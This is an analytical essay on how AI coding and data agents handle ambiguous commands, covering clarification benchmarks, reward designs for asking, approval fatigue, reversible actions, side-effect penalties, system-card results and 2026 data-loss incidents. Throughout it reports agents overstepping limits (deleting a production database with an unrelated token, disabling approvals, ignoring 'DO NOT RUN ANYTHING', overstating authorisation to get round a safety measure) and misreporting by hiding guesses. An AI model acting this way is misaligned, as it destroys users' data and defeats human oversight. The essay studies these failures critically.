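An agent also has to use the answer. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files needed changing, was told, and then searched the code for them anyway. It fixed 52 per cent of the problems where it had been told this and 55 per cent of the others. All the models in this experiment are now old, so the results are better evidence that answers can help than of how often current agents ask.

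*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes that are hard to notice afterwards. In 51 of its tasks, the agent had to build a model that predicts one column of a table. For example, a bicycle-hire task originally asked the agent to predict "count". The ambiguous version renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict "value".

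Five agents predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 per cent of these tasks, about the error rate expected from guessing between two equally plausible columns. Their fault was that they hardly ever disclosed the guess. At most 4 per cent of an agent's final answers mentioned the ambiguity in a way that would let the user correct the choice. The submitted work looked finished and ran without errors.

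When Stoisser and colleagues let the agents ask one question of up to 50 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong predictions fell from 39 to 4 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 63 to 24 per cent. The answers were always truthful, relevant and immediate, so real speakers would probably help less, though they can answer more than one question.

### Whether agents ask when it matters

These experiments also need to include clear tasks, because an agent that asks about everything would do well on the ambiguous ones. Stoisser and colleagues gave agents both kinds, with instructions that either encouraged questions or discouraged unnecessary ones. When unnecessary questions were discouraged, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94 per cent of the tasks with an ambiguous column and on none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal.

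The same instructions worked badly on another 61 tasks, which didn't say how the results would be scored. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about only 5 per cent of these and GPT-5.4 asked about none. A likely reason is that two columns called "val_1" and "val_2" make the ambiguity obvious, but an agent can fill in a missing scoring rule with a familiar default without noticing it has made a choice. This would also help explain the missing constraints in *AM-Bench*.

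When the instructions encouraged questions more strongly, agents asked about more of the ambiguous tasks but also asked many needless questions about clear ones. In the tasks about columns, 88 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can score at most 25 per cent.

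None of the 17 models reached 60 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4. On average, models acted correctly in 81 per cent of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59 per cent of the others.

The value-of-a-question formula implies that an agent should be more willing to hold back when a mistake would do more harm. Liu and colleagues found little sign of this. When the right response was to refuse or ask, models did so in 63 per cent of tasks that involved changing data or sending something, and in 62 per cent of tasks that only called for a report. The comparison is rough, because some changes are trivial and some false reports are harmful, but it suggests that the agents gave too little weight to the consequences of their actions.

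*LHAW* offers more encouraging evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing information was essential and the instructions described a user waiting to answer, compared with 0.22 when agents could infer the information and the instructions described a busy user. So it responded both to the need for an answer and to how much asking would inconvenience the user, though it still made many mistakes.

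When an agent asks also matters. Liu and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Several agents cancelled the flight before checking whether they could make the new booking, which left the user with neither. Asking the user at that point was of little use, because no answer could undo the cancellation. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, agents had seen it and carried on in 74 per cent of the cases they got wrong.

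There is less evidence about agents in everyday use. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the agent paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* adds that it asked roughly twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a software vendor's summary of the study, reports that 35 per cent of the pauses offered a choice of approaches and 13 per cent sought to clarify a vague request.

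These figures show that at least one widely used agent stops to ask, unlike most of the models in *Ambig-SWE*, but not whether it asked before the actions that could do the most damage. A count of pauses also leaves out the times the agent should have asked and didn't, which matter most to someone who has lost their accounts.

### Training agents to ask

Developers mostly train language models to answer, and a model that answers immediately may never learn which questions would have helped. Two methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning to reward a model for asking questions. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

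*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method with one reward for asking a useful question and another for asking at the right time. In the paper's main example, someone asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks "Could you provide more context?", gets the same request reworded, and answers wrongly. The trained model asks which period the person means, is told 2019, and gives the right figure.

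The reward for usefulness compares how probable the right answer looks with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

A copy of the model that doesn't change during training computes the probability of the right answer before and after the reply. If the reply raises that probability from 0.45 to 0.90, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. A reply that only repeats the request doesn't change the probability, so the gain is zero. Li and colleagues multiply the gain by 0.3 before adding it to the reward for a correct final answer.

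The reward for timing depends on whether the request was really ambiguous, which the training data record.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear request | −0.30 | 0 |

Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables. Its answers scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the right answers, while the same model trained only to imitate example conversations scored 0.581. It asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of the clear ones. When trained without the timing reward, it asked on only 17 per cent of the ambiguous requests. When trained without the usefulness reward, it asked on 76 per cent of them, but its answers after asking were worse.

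Only about 16 per cent of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so the 26 per cent figure means that roughly three in five of the trained model's questions were needless. The penalties are also the same however much damage a mistake would do, so a model trained this way learns to ask about ambiguity even when it makes no practical difference. To train an agent that can delete records, developers would need to penalise not asking more heavily when a wrong guess would do more damage.

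Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate model that watches an agent at work and decides whether to put a question to the user. Its reward is the change in the average log probability of the user's true goal after the exchange:

R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)]

L is the length of the written goal, so long goals don't produce larger rewards than short ones. If the model stays silent, the reward is zero. During training, the simulated user reveals information only in response to a specific, relevant question. Otherwise the model could earn rewards by asking an overly helpful user generic questions.

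Deng and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with five different models as the agent. It raised the success rate by a small amount, 3.7 per cent on average, and added about 0.3 steps. In one set of tests, agents succeeded in 15.4 per cent of tasks without any questions and 17.8 per cent with the trained questioner. When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2 per cent, so questions that look good to a judge may not help the agent finish the task.

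The two methods differ in which model calculates the probabilities. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training. When Li and colleagues tried this in their own method, scores fell from 0.795 to 0.607, perhaps because the standard shifted as the model changed. The settings are different enough that both choices could be right.

Both rewards also depend on the user having a definite goal before the question is asked. A user who hasn't decided how old an "old" account must be has no such goal, so the rewards have nothing to measure.

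### Needless questions, delay and approval by habit

*LHAW* gives some idea of how quickly extra questions become less useful. When the instructions said that the user was a busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When they described a user ready to answer, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, and the next 142 about 0.06 each. The extra questions still helped, but a busy user might reasonably have preferred not to get them.

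When an agent stops to ask a question, the delay can do more harm than the interruption. An agent that starts work at midnight and has a question five minutes later may wait until morning for an answer. Meanwhile, it can take steps that change nothing, such as counting the records each reading of the command covers, but it can't finish the task. A speaker who expects to be away can avoid some of this delay by asking the agent to raise its questions before it starts.

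A subtler problem with asking is that people stop reading what they approve. Many harnesses require permission before each command that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reader would have approved them too.

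An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. But lack of interest in the project alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, which is what we'd expect if people approve by habit.

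In the database case, then, permission from an inattentive speaker offers little protection. Suppose an agent proposes I, which has an 80 per cent chance of being wrong, and the speaker catches a wrong proposal as rarely as the testers did. The expected loss is at least 0.80 × 0.864 × 100, or about 69, compared with 3.5 for doing D without asking.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, and in August 2026 the company made it the default for most individual and team subscribers. Fatigue doesn't affect the check, but it has to interpret the user's command too. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the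 PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

People pay more attention to some requests than others. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run a single command. A plan contains more to object to, which may explain part of the difference, but it also shows the speaker how the agent has understood the job while changing course is still very easy. A speaker who reads "delete 1,900 records, including 1,500 inactive accounts" in a plan has a fair chance of spotting the mistake, but is much less likely to spot it in a database command that follows fifty others.

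## Choosing the narrow and reversible reading

If nobody answers an agent's question, or someone approves its request without reading it, the agent still has to decide what to do. It can fall back on conservative interpretation, which means carrying out the plausible reading that changes least and is easiest to undo.

Choosing the narrow and reversible reading makes sense when doing too much does more harm than doing too little. If carrying out I when the speaker meant D causes a loss of 100, and the reverse mistake causes a loss of 5, then even an agent that is 90 per cent sure of I should do D, the less likely reading.

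Such an agent hasn't concluded that the speaker meant D, and its report should make that clear: "I removed the 400 exact duplicates and left the 1,500 inactive accounts, which you may also want to delete." Otherwise a speaker who meant I may think the job is finished. The agent also shouldn't save D as the meaning of "clean up" for next time, because it chose D for safety and learned nothing about what the speaker wants.

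### Narrow, reversible and inactive

Someone who tells an agent to "be careful" could want it to change very little, to make only reversible changes, or to do nothing.

| What the agent does | Is it narrow? | Can somebody undo the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently deletes one customer's only record | Yes | No |
| Hides all 10,000 records from every program until someone clears a setting | No | Yes, though billing stops in the meantime |
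| Moves the 400 duplicates to a separate table | Fairly | Yes |
| Waits while tonight's catalogue mailing goes out | It changes nothing | No, 400 second copies are in the post |

F deletes nothing, but it may not be the safest reading, because it may rewrite thousands of records and rewriting can destroy information. It is reversible only if the agent saves the old values. Suppose some staff entered dates with the day first and others with the month first, so "03/04/2025" could be 3 April or 4 March. If the agent guesses, converts every date to one style and keeps no copy of the originals, nobody can later tell which dates it got wrong.

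### A reversible step in place of a question

Permanently removing the duplicates had an expected loss of 3.5. Most of that, 2.5, came from the chance that the speaker meant F and didn't want anything deleted. Suppose the agent instead moves the duplicates to a table from which the speaker can restore them. The loss from doing D when the speaker meant F falls from 10 to 1, and the expected loss becomes

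0.55 × 0 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25.

Asking lowers the payoff by 2, so even a question that always gets the right answer is no longer worth asking. The agent should move the duplicates and tell the speaker where it put them.

The report can partly replace a question, since the speaker can still object. It also suits speakers who haven't decided what they want, because they can react to a real result instead of imagining one. But it helps only if the speaker notices a mistake in time. Suppose the agent empties the separate table after 30 days, and q is the probability that a speaker who meant F notices the mistake before then. The expected loss is 3.5 − 2.25q, so asking first is better if q is below two-thirds. Speakers who approve requests by habit may not read reports either, so the agent shouldn't assume that q is high.

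Reversibility can also justify a broader reading. In the privacy officer example, reading I had a probability of 0.79. If the agent acts on I by permanently deleting the inactive accounts, the expected loss is 0.21 × 100 = 21, so it should act on D. Suppose the agent can instead move the accounts to a recoverable table, which reduces the loss from wrongly acting on I to 10. The expected loss is then 0.21 × 10 = 2.1 for I and at least 3.95 for D, so the agent should act on I. It can delete the accounts permanently once the officer has looked at the list.

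A reversible step can't always replace a question. If the speaker wants to free disk space, moving records from one table to another doesn't help, and if a customer has asked the company to erase their data, keeping a recoverable copy doesn't fulfill the request. Sending a payment or an email can't be made reversible, so the agent can prepare a draft but then has to ask someone to approve it.

Effects can also spread before anyone undoes the change. Thirty of the duplicates have orders attached, and an overnight program might cancel any order whose customer record is missing. Restoring the records the next morning wouldn't bring back the orders. The agent has to check what else uses the data before relying on reversibility.

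### Penalties for side effects

Researchers tried to build this kind of caution into agents before language models could run commands. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, considered agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase unless someone remembered to penalise breaking it. Nobody can list everything an agent might break, so they subtracted a general penalty for changing things:

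total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state is from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds the agent saves by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

The obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, can give the agent a reason to interfere with other people's actions. In a simulated sushi restaurant described by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. With the same baseline, a database agent would have a reason to stop customers from closing their own accounts.

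Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. This removes the reason to interfere with the sushi but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as a side effect. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step, then projecting both courses forward to catch delayed effects.

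The measure of change matters as much as the baseline. A simple measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, their alternative, averages the loss of options over every possible state s:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s, and |S| is the number of states.

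This works in their simulations but not in a simple model of the database. Suppose each record is either present or permanently gone, and R is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it can't. Deleting one record rules out the half of all states that contain it, and deleting k records rules out 1 − 1/2ᵏ of all states. That fraction is already 0.999 for ten records, so the 400 deletions in D and the 1,900 in I both score almost exactly 1.

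Krakovna and colleagues also tested a related measure, attainable utility, which scores an action by how much it changes what the agent could achieve under a range of goals. If the goals are to keep record 1, to keep record 2 and so on, D scores 0.04 and I scores 0.19. This ranking is sensible, but only because we chose goals that weight every record equally. The measure still counts the loss of an exact copy as much as the loss of a customer's only record.

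Critics of conservative interpretation can fairly object that deciding which reading is narrowest can itself require interpretation, because it depends on what the agent thinks matters. F is narrowest if we count deletions, but D may be narrowest if we count altered records, and D loses no information if one copy of each duplicate survives. The agent needs to make that judgement only when neither reading contains the other, as with D and F. Reading I consists of everything in D plus another 1,500 deletions, so any reasonable measure should rank D as narrower than I, or at least no broader.

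### What an unbroken vase reveals

A penalty for all change also discourages changes that people want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) suggested that an agent could learn which changes matter by observing its environment. People have already been acting there, so its present state partly reflects what they want. If someone has been walking around a room with a vase in it and the vase is intact, they probably took care not to break it.

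Their method considers each set of preferences θ that Alice might have and asks how likely those preferences were to produce the state s₀ that the robot finds:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in s₀.

The method then favours the preferences that make the present state most likely. Shah and colleagues compared it with two kinds of penalty in small simulated worlds.

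| What the robot should do | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferring Alice's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the room without breaking the vase | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Also avoid a moving toy train | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples, given only a basket with two apples in it | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, though nobody has said to | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
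| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The robot that minimised all change immediately broke the toy train to keep it in the same place. In the battery task, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery, so the train stopped.

The inference method failed with the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from finding it intact. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase.

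For the database, the strength of the evidence against I depends on whether anyone had a reason to remove the inactive accounts and left them alone. If staff have cleaned up the database every January and kept those accounts each time, that is good evidence against I. If nobody has ever looked at the accounts, they are like the distant vase. Records stay in a database by default, as the unwanted duplicates have, so the accounts' presence alone is weak evidence that anyone wants them.

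A speaker who gives a command wants something to change, but Shah and colleagues recognise that preferences inferred from the present state will usually favour keeping things as they are. They added the inferred preferences to those specified by the task, though they suggested that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask. A database agent could write, "These accounts have survived three clean-ups. Do you want them deleted this time?"

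*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extended the idea by treating the state of a room as one of many kinds of choice from which a robot can learn. If a carpet has no footprints on it, people have probably avoided walking there, and the robot should too. The original method had to consider every possible history, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, instead trained models to work backwards from the present. Their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state in a skilled performance.

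### How agents handle unclear targets

UnderSpecBench (Ji et al., July 2026) uses 2,208 maintenance instructions to test whether today's agents stay within narrow limits. Its 69 task families include deleting stale code branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts, and each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool feature. The instructions vary in how clearly they specify the action and its object, and in how much damage a mistake could do.

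Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of harness and model. The agents worked in isolated environments and didn't need permission for individual actions. For each task, a fixed program compared the environment before and after the run. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. It crossed a boundary if the agent changed the wrong object or went further than the task required.

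| Harness and model | Safe success, all runs | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, runs in which the agent acted | Asked a question, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
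| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs crossed a boundary, but it doesn't say that this range covers only runs in which agents acted. Agents held back in many runs, and the range for all runs is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. The lower range is closer to what a user would experience in this test, while the higher one shows how poor the agents' judgement was once they had decided to act.

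DeepSeek-v4 completed the most tasks safely and also crossed the most boundaries, because it acted in 83 per cent of runs. A test that counted only finished tasks would have made it look like the best of the five.

The next table covers only runs in which an agent acted and compares the two ends of each axis.

| Instruction | Safe success | Changed the wrong object | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
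| Object clearest | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Object least clear | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action least clear | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained damage | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Wide damage | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Commands that were unclear about the object did far more harm than those that were unclear about the action. Agents could often work out what to do with the right object, but when several objects fitted the description, they picked a plausible one and went ahead.

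Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). The case for conservative interpretation depends on the size of the possible loss, so a conservative agent should have acted much less often when a mistake could spread. However, the two groups of runs differed only in the wording of the instruction. An agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same files and services in both, which may have weakened the warning.

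Agents asked more questions as the object became less clear, but hardly any more as the danger grew. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose only from 42.0 to 47.1 per cent as danger increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear object gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas a dangerous task may have no missing information to ask about.

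These results show a limitation of choosing the narrow reading. It works for D and I because D is part of I, so an agent that does D has finished the task if D was meant and started it if I was meant. But if the command is "delete the old backup" and there are three old backups, deleting one is not a step towards deleting another. Deleting only one is still the narrow choice, but an agent with no other information will pick the wrong one two times in three. It needs to ask which one was meant or move the backup somewhere it can be recovered from.

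A narrow instruction can also have wide effects. Agents exceeded the scope in 14.4 to 37.6 per cent of runs on tasks that changed a single self-contained object, such as a build folder. The rate was 59.8 per cent for deployment and traffic control and 77.2 per cent for infrastructure and monitoring, where changing one setting can affect every service that shares it. Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a sign of a trend, not a precise estimate. They note that their scoring recognises only one safe action per task, so an agent that took a sensible alternative may have received no credit.

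### Newer models and destructive actions

All the models in UnderSpecBench were small or are now out of date. More recent evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplace programs such as email, project management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately gave the tasks ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval.

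| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

This is a large improvement in two months, so nobody should apply the rates in UnderSpecBench to current models. The confirmation policy helped the older model much more than the newer one, which suggests that Astra had already learned much of the restraint the policy requires. In another internal test, on business tasks that included deleting data, OpenAI found that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7 per cent less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

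OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff with each model. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI attributes much of this kind of behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively, as if anything not plainly forbidden were allowed. In one case, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

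The UK AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, so the first figure may overstate what it would do in reality. Still, the difference shows how much this model's restraint depended on someone stating the limit.

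Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. In very rare cases during internal use, it also got round a safety measure by overstating what the user had authorised.

Better interpretation won't prevent every destructive action, because an agent can understand the limits and cross them anyway. Anthropic found that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware it was transgressing. A lower rate of such actions also doesn't guarantee less harm. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes that model as the best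 aligned Anthropic had released at the time and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, partly because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong.

### When caution costs too much

An agent can avoid every destructive action by doing nothing, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures caution and finished work together. In its test, agents had to complete a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites and the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, but both scored 0.44 when the test also required a correct result. OpenAI gives no such combined score for Astra's workplace tests, so Astra's low rate of unintended outcomes doesn't show how much of the work it finished.

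A habit of caution might also change how speakers write commands. If an agent always does the minimum, a frustrated speaker may start writing "delete everything old, no exceptions", and the agent will then delete accounts the speaker would have wanted to keep. But caution can also make short commands clearer, provided the agent follows the same policy every time and the speaker knows it. A speaker who knows that the agent will remove only duplicates when told to "clean up" has a reason to mention the inactive accounts if they should go too.

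Sometimes doing part of a job is worse than doing all of it or none of it. An agent that moves the thirty duplicates with orders attached, but stops before linking those orders to the remaining records, has changed less than one that finishes, but it has left thirty customers' orders without an owner. The agent should look for the narrowest set of steps that leaves the database working, which may include changes the speaker never mentioned.

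The most serious objection is that inaction can cause harm. Suppose an agent is told to "Remove the infected files" during a virus outbreak, and it isn't clear whether one suspicious file counts. Leaving an infected file in place might cause a loss of 100 as the virus spreads, while deleting a clean file that has a backup might cause a loss of 5. These are the numbers for D and I, swapped. The agent should now remove the file if the chance that it is infected is above about 5 per cent, so the broad reading is safer.

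Someone can accept this if they defend conservative interpretation as a rule about losses, but not if they defend it as a rule about changing as little as possible. In the virus case, the agent can still make the broad reading reversible by moving every suspicious file to a quarantine folder. The files can't run there, and the speaker can restore any that turn out to be clean.

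## Whether recent data losses came from misread instructions

In 2026 several people reported that agents had destroyed their files or databases. In the best-documented incidents, the agent seems to have made some mistake other than misinterpreting a command. Ji and colleagues attribute one incident, which they use to motivate their benchmark, to an instruction that didn't enforce its limits. If that cause is typical, agents would avoid a lot of damage by interpreting commands better.

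### Four possible causes

Suppose a speaker asks an agent to clean up the customer database, meaning D, and later finds 1,500 customers missing from it. The loss could have any of four causes.

| Cause | How the customers were lost | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the command | It thought the speaker meant I | A better guess, a question or a narrower reading |
| The agent was wrong about the facts | It took customers with the same name for duplicates | Comparing the records more closely |
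| The agent exceeded the task to get past an obstacle | A safety check blocked the deletion, so it switched the check off | Stopping to report the obstacle |
| The agent lost or ignored a stated limit | The speaker had told it to keep all inactive accounts | A control that doesn't depend on the agent's memory or obedience |

One test for misreading is whether the agent would have done the same thing if the speaker had spelled out exactly what they wanted. If so, unclear wording did not cause the data loss.

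The test is harder to apply to the third cause. An agent might switch off a safety check because it reads the command as permitting anything that completes the task. OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to agents reading instructions too permissively. Causes can also combine, as they did in the first incident.

### PocketOS, April

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it lost its production database, the live one its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

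The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane says it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It needed a token, a key that lets a program control a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that the token could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the production data, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

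The loss happened mainly because the agent went beyond its task to get past an obstacle. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, so deleting a staging volume would also have been wrong. By its own account, the agent also wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the agent acted on production because the instruction didn't enforce the staging limit. Crane doesn't quote the instruction, so nobody can check its wording. But if the agent's explanation is right, it already believed it was staying within staging, so adding "staging only" would have made no difference, though "don't delete anything" might have.

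Crane also argues that the agent broke its safety rules, as the agent admitted. The main rule it quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that records the history of a project's files, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't explicitly forbid it. But a sensible reader would see that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to a customer database, so the agent had good reason to stop.

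Crane mentions a better example of the fourth cause. In December 2025, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted that there was a critical bug in how the program enforced such limits, so the harness caused at least part of the failure.

### The Opus 5 database, July

In July, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. Alexander Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had allowed the agent to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

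The agent used Prisma, a program for managing changes to a database's structure. Prisma can try out changes on a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma reset all 22 live tables. It then began to rebuild them from an outdated set of changes that didn't include two of the tables. The site lost its user records, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though the developer could restore much of this from backups and other sources.

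This was a factual error. According to Antipov, the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. It may instead have known the database was live but not that Prisma would empty it. The command it ran, "migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison. In either case, a clearer description of the pages the developer wanted would not have helped.

### The 48,000 files, September

In September, a developer was using Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its repairs there, and leave the original working environment alone. The first ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

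Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that an existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the original files, and the script followed them and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer counts the other 48,218 as originals. The script also damaged the project's git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

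This loss is best classified as another factual error rather than the fourth cause, even though the developer had stated a limit and the agent broke it. The agent was trying to delete the old mirror, which was part of the job, and failed to recognise that 614 of the folders led outside it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it had decided to ignore the limit or had forgotten it, as can happen when an early instruction drops out of a model's context window. The agent did write its own script to get past an obstacle, but a script that stopped at the junctions would have done what the developer wanted.

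### William Baude's lecture notes, November

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He later recovered the files through Dropbox.

The agent probably didn't misread its instructions, since nobody would normally take a request to renumber pages as a request to delete the notes. It might have mistaken the originals for spare copies, or deleted them to get past a problem with saving the new version. It told Baude that it had deleted the files through its own carelessness, which is consistent with both explanations. We can't determine the cause without a record of the commands it ran.

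### What an agent's apology shows

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the people who lost data and from the agents themselves.

| Incident | Most likely cause | Evidence from anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Exceeded the task, with a factual error | Railway confirms the deletion, but not the task or the agent's reasons |
| Opus 5 database | Factual error | None reported beyond the developer's Reddit post |
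| 48,000 files | Factual error | None; Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed the scale |
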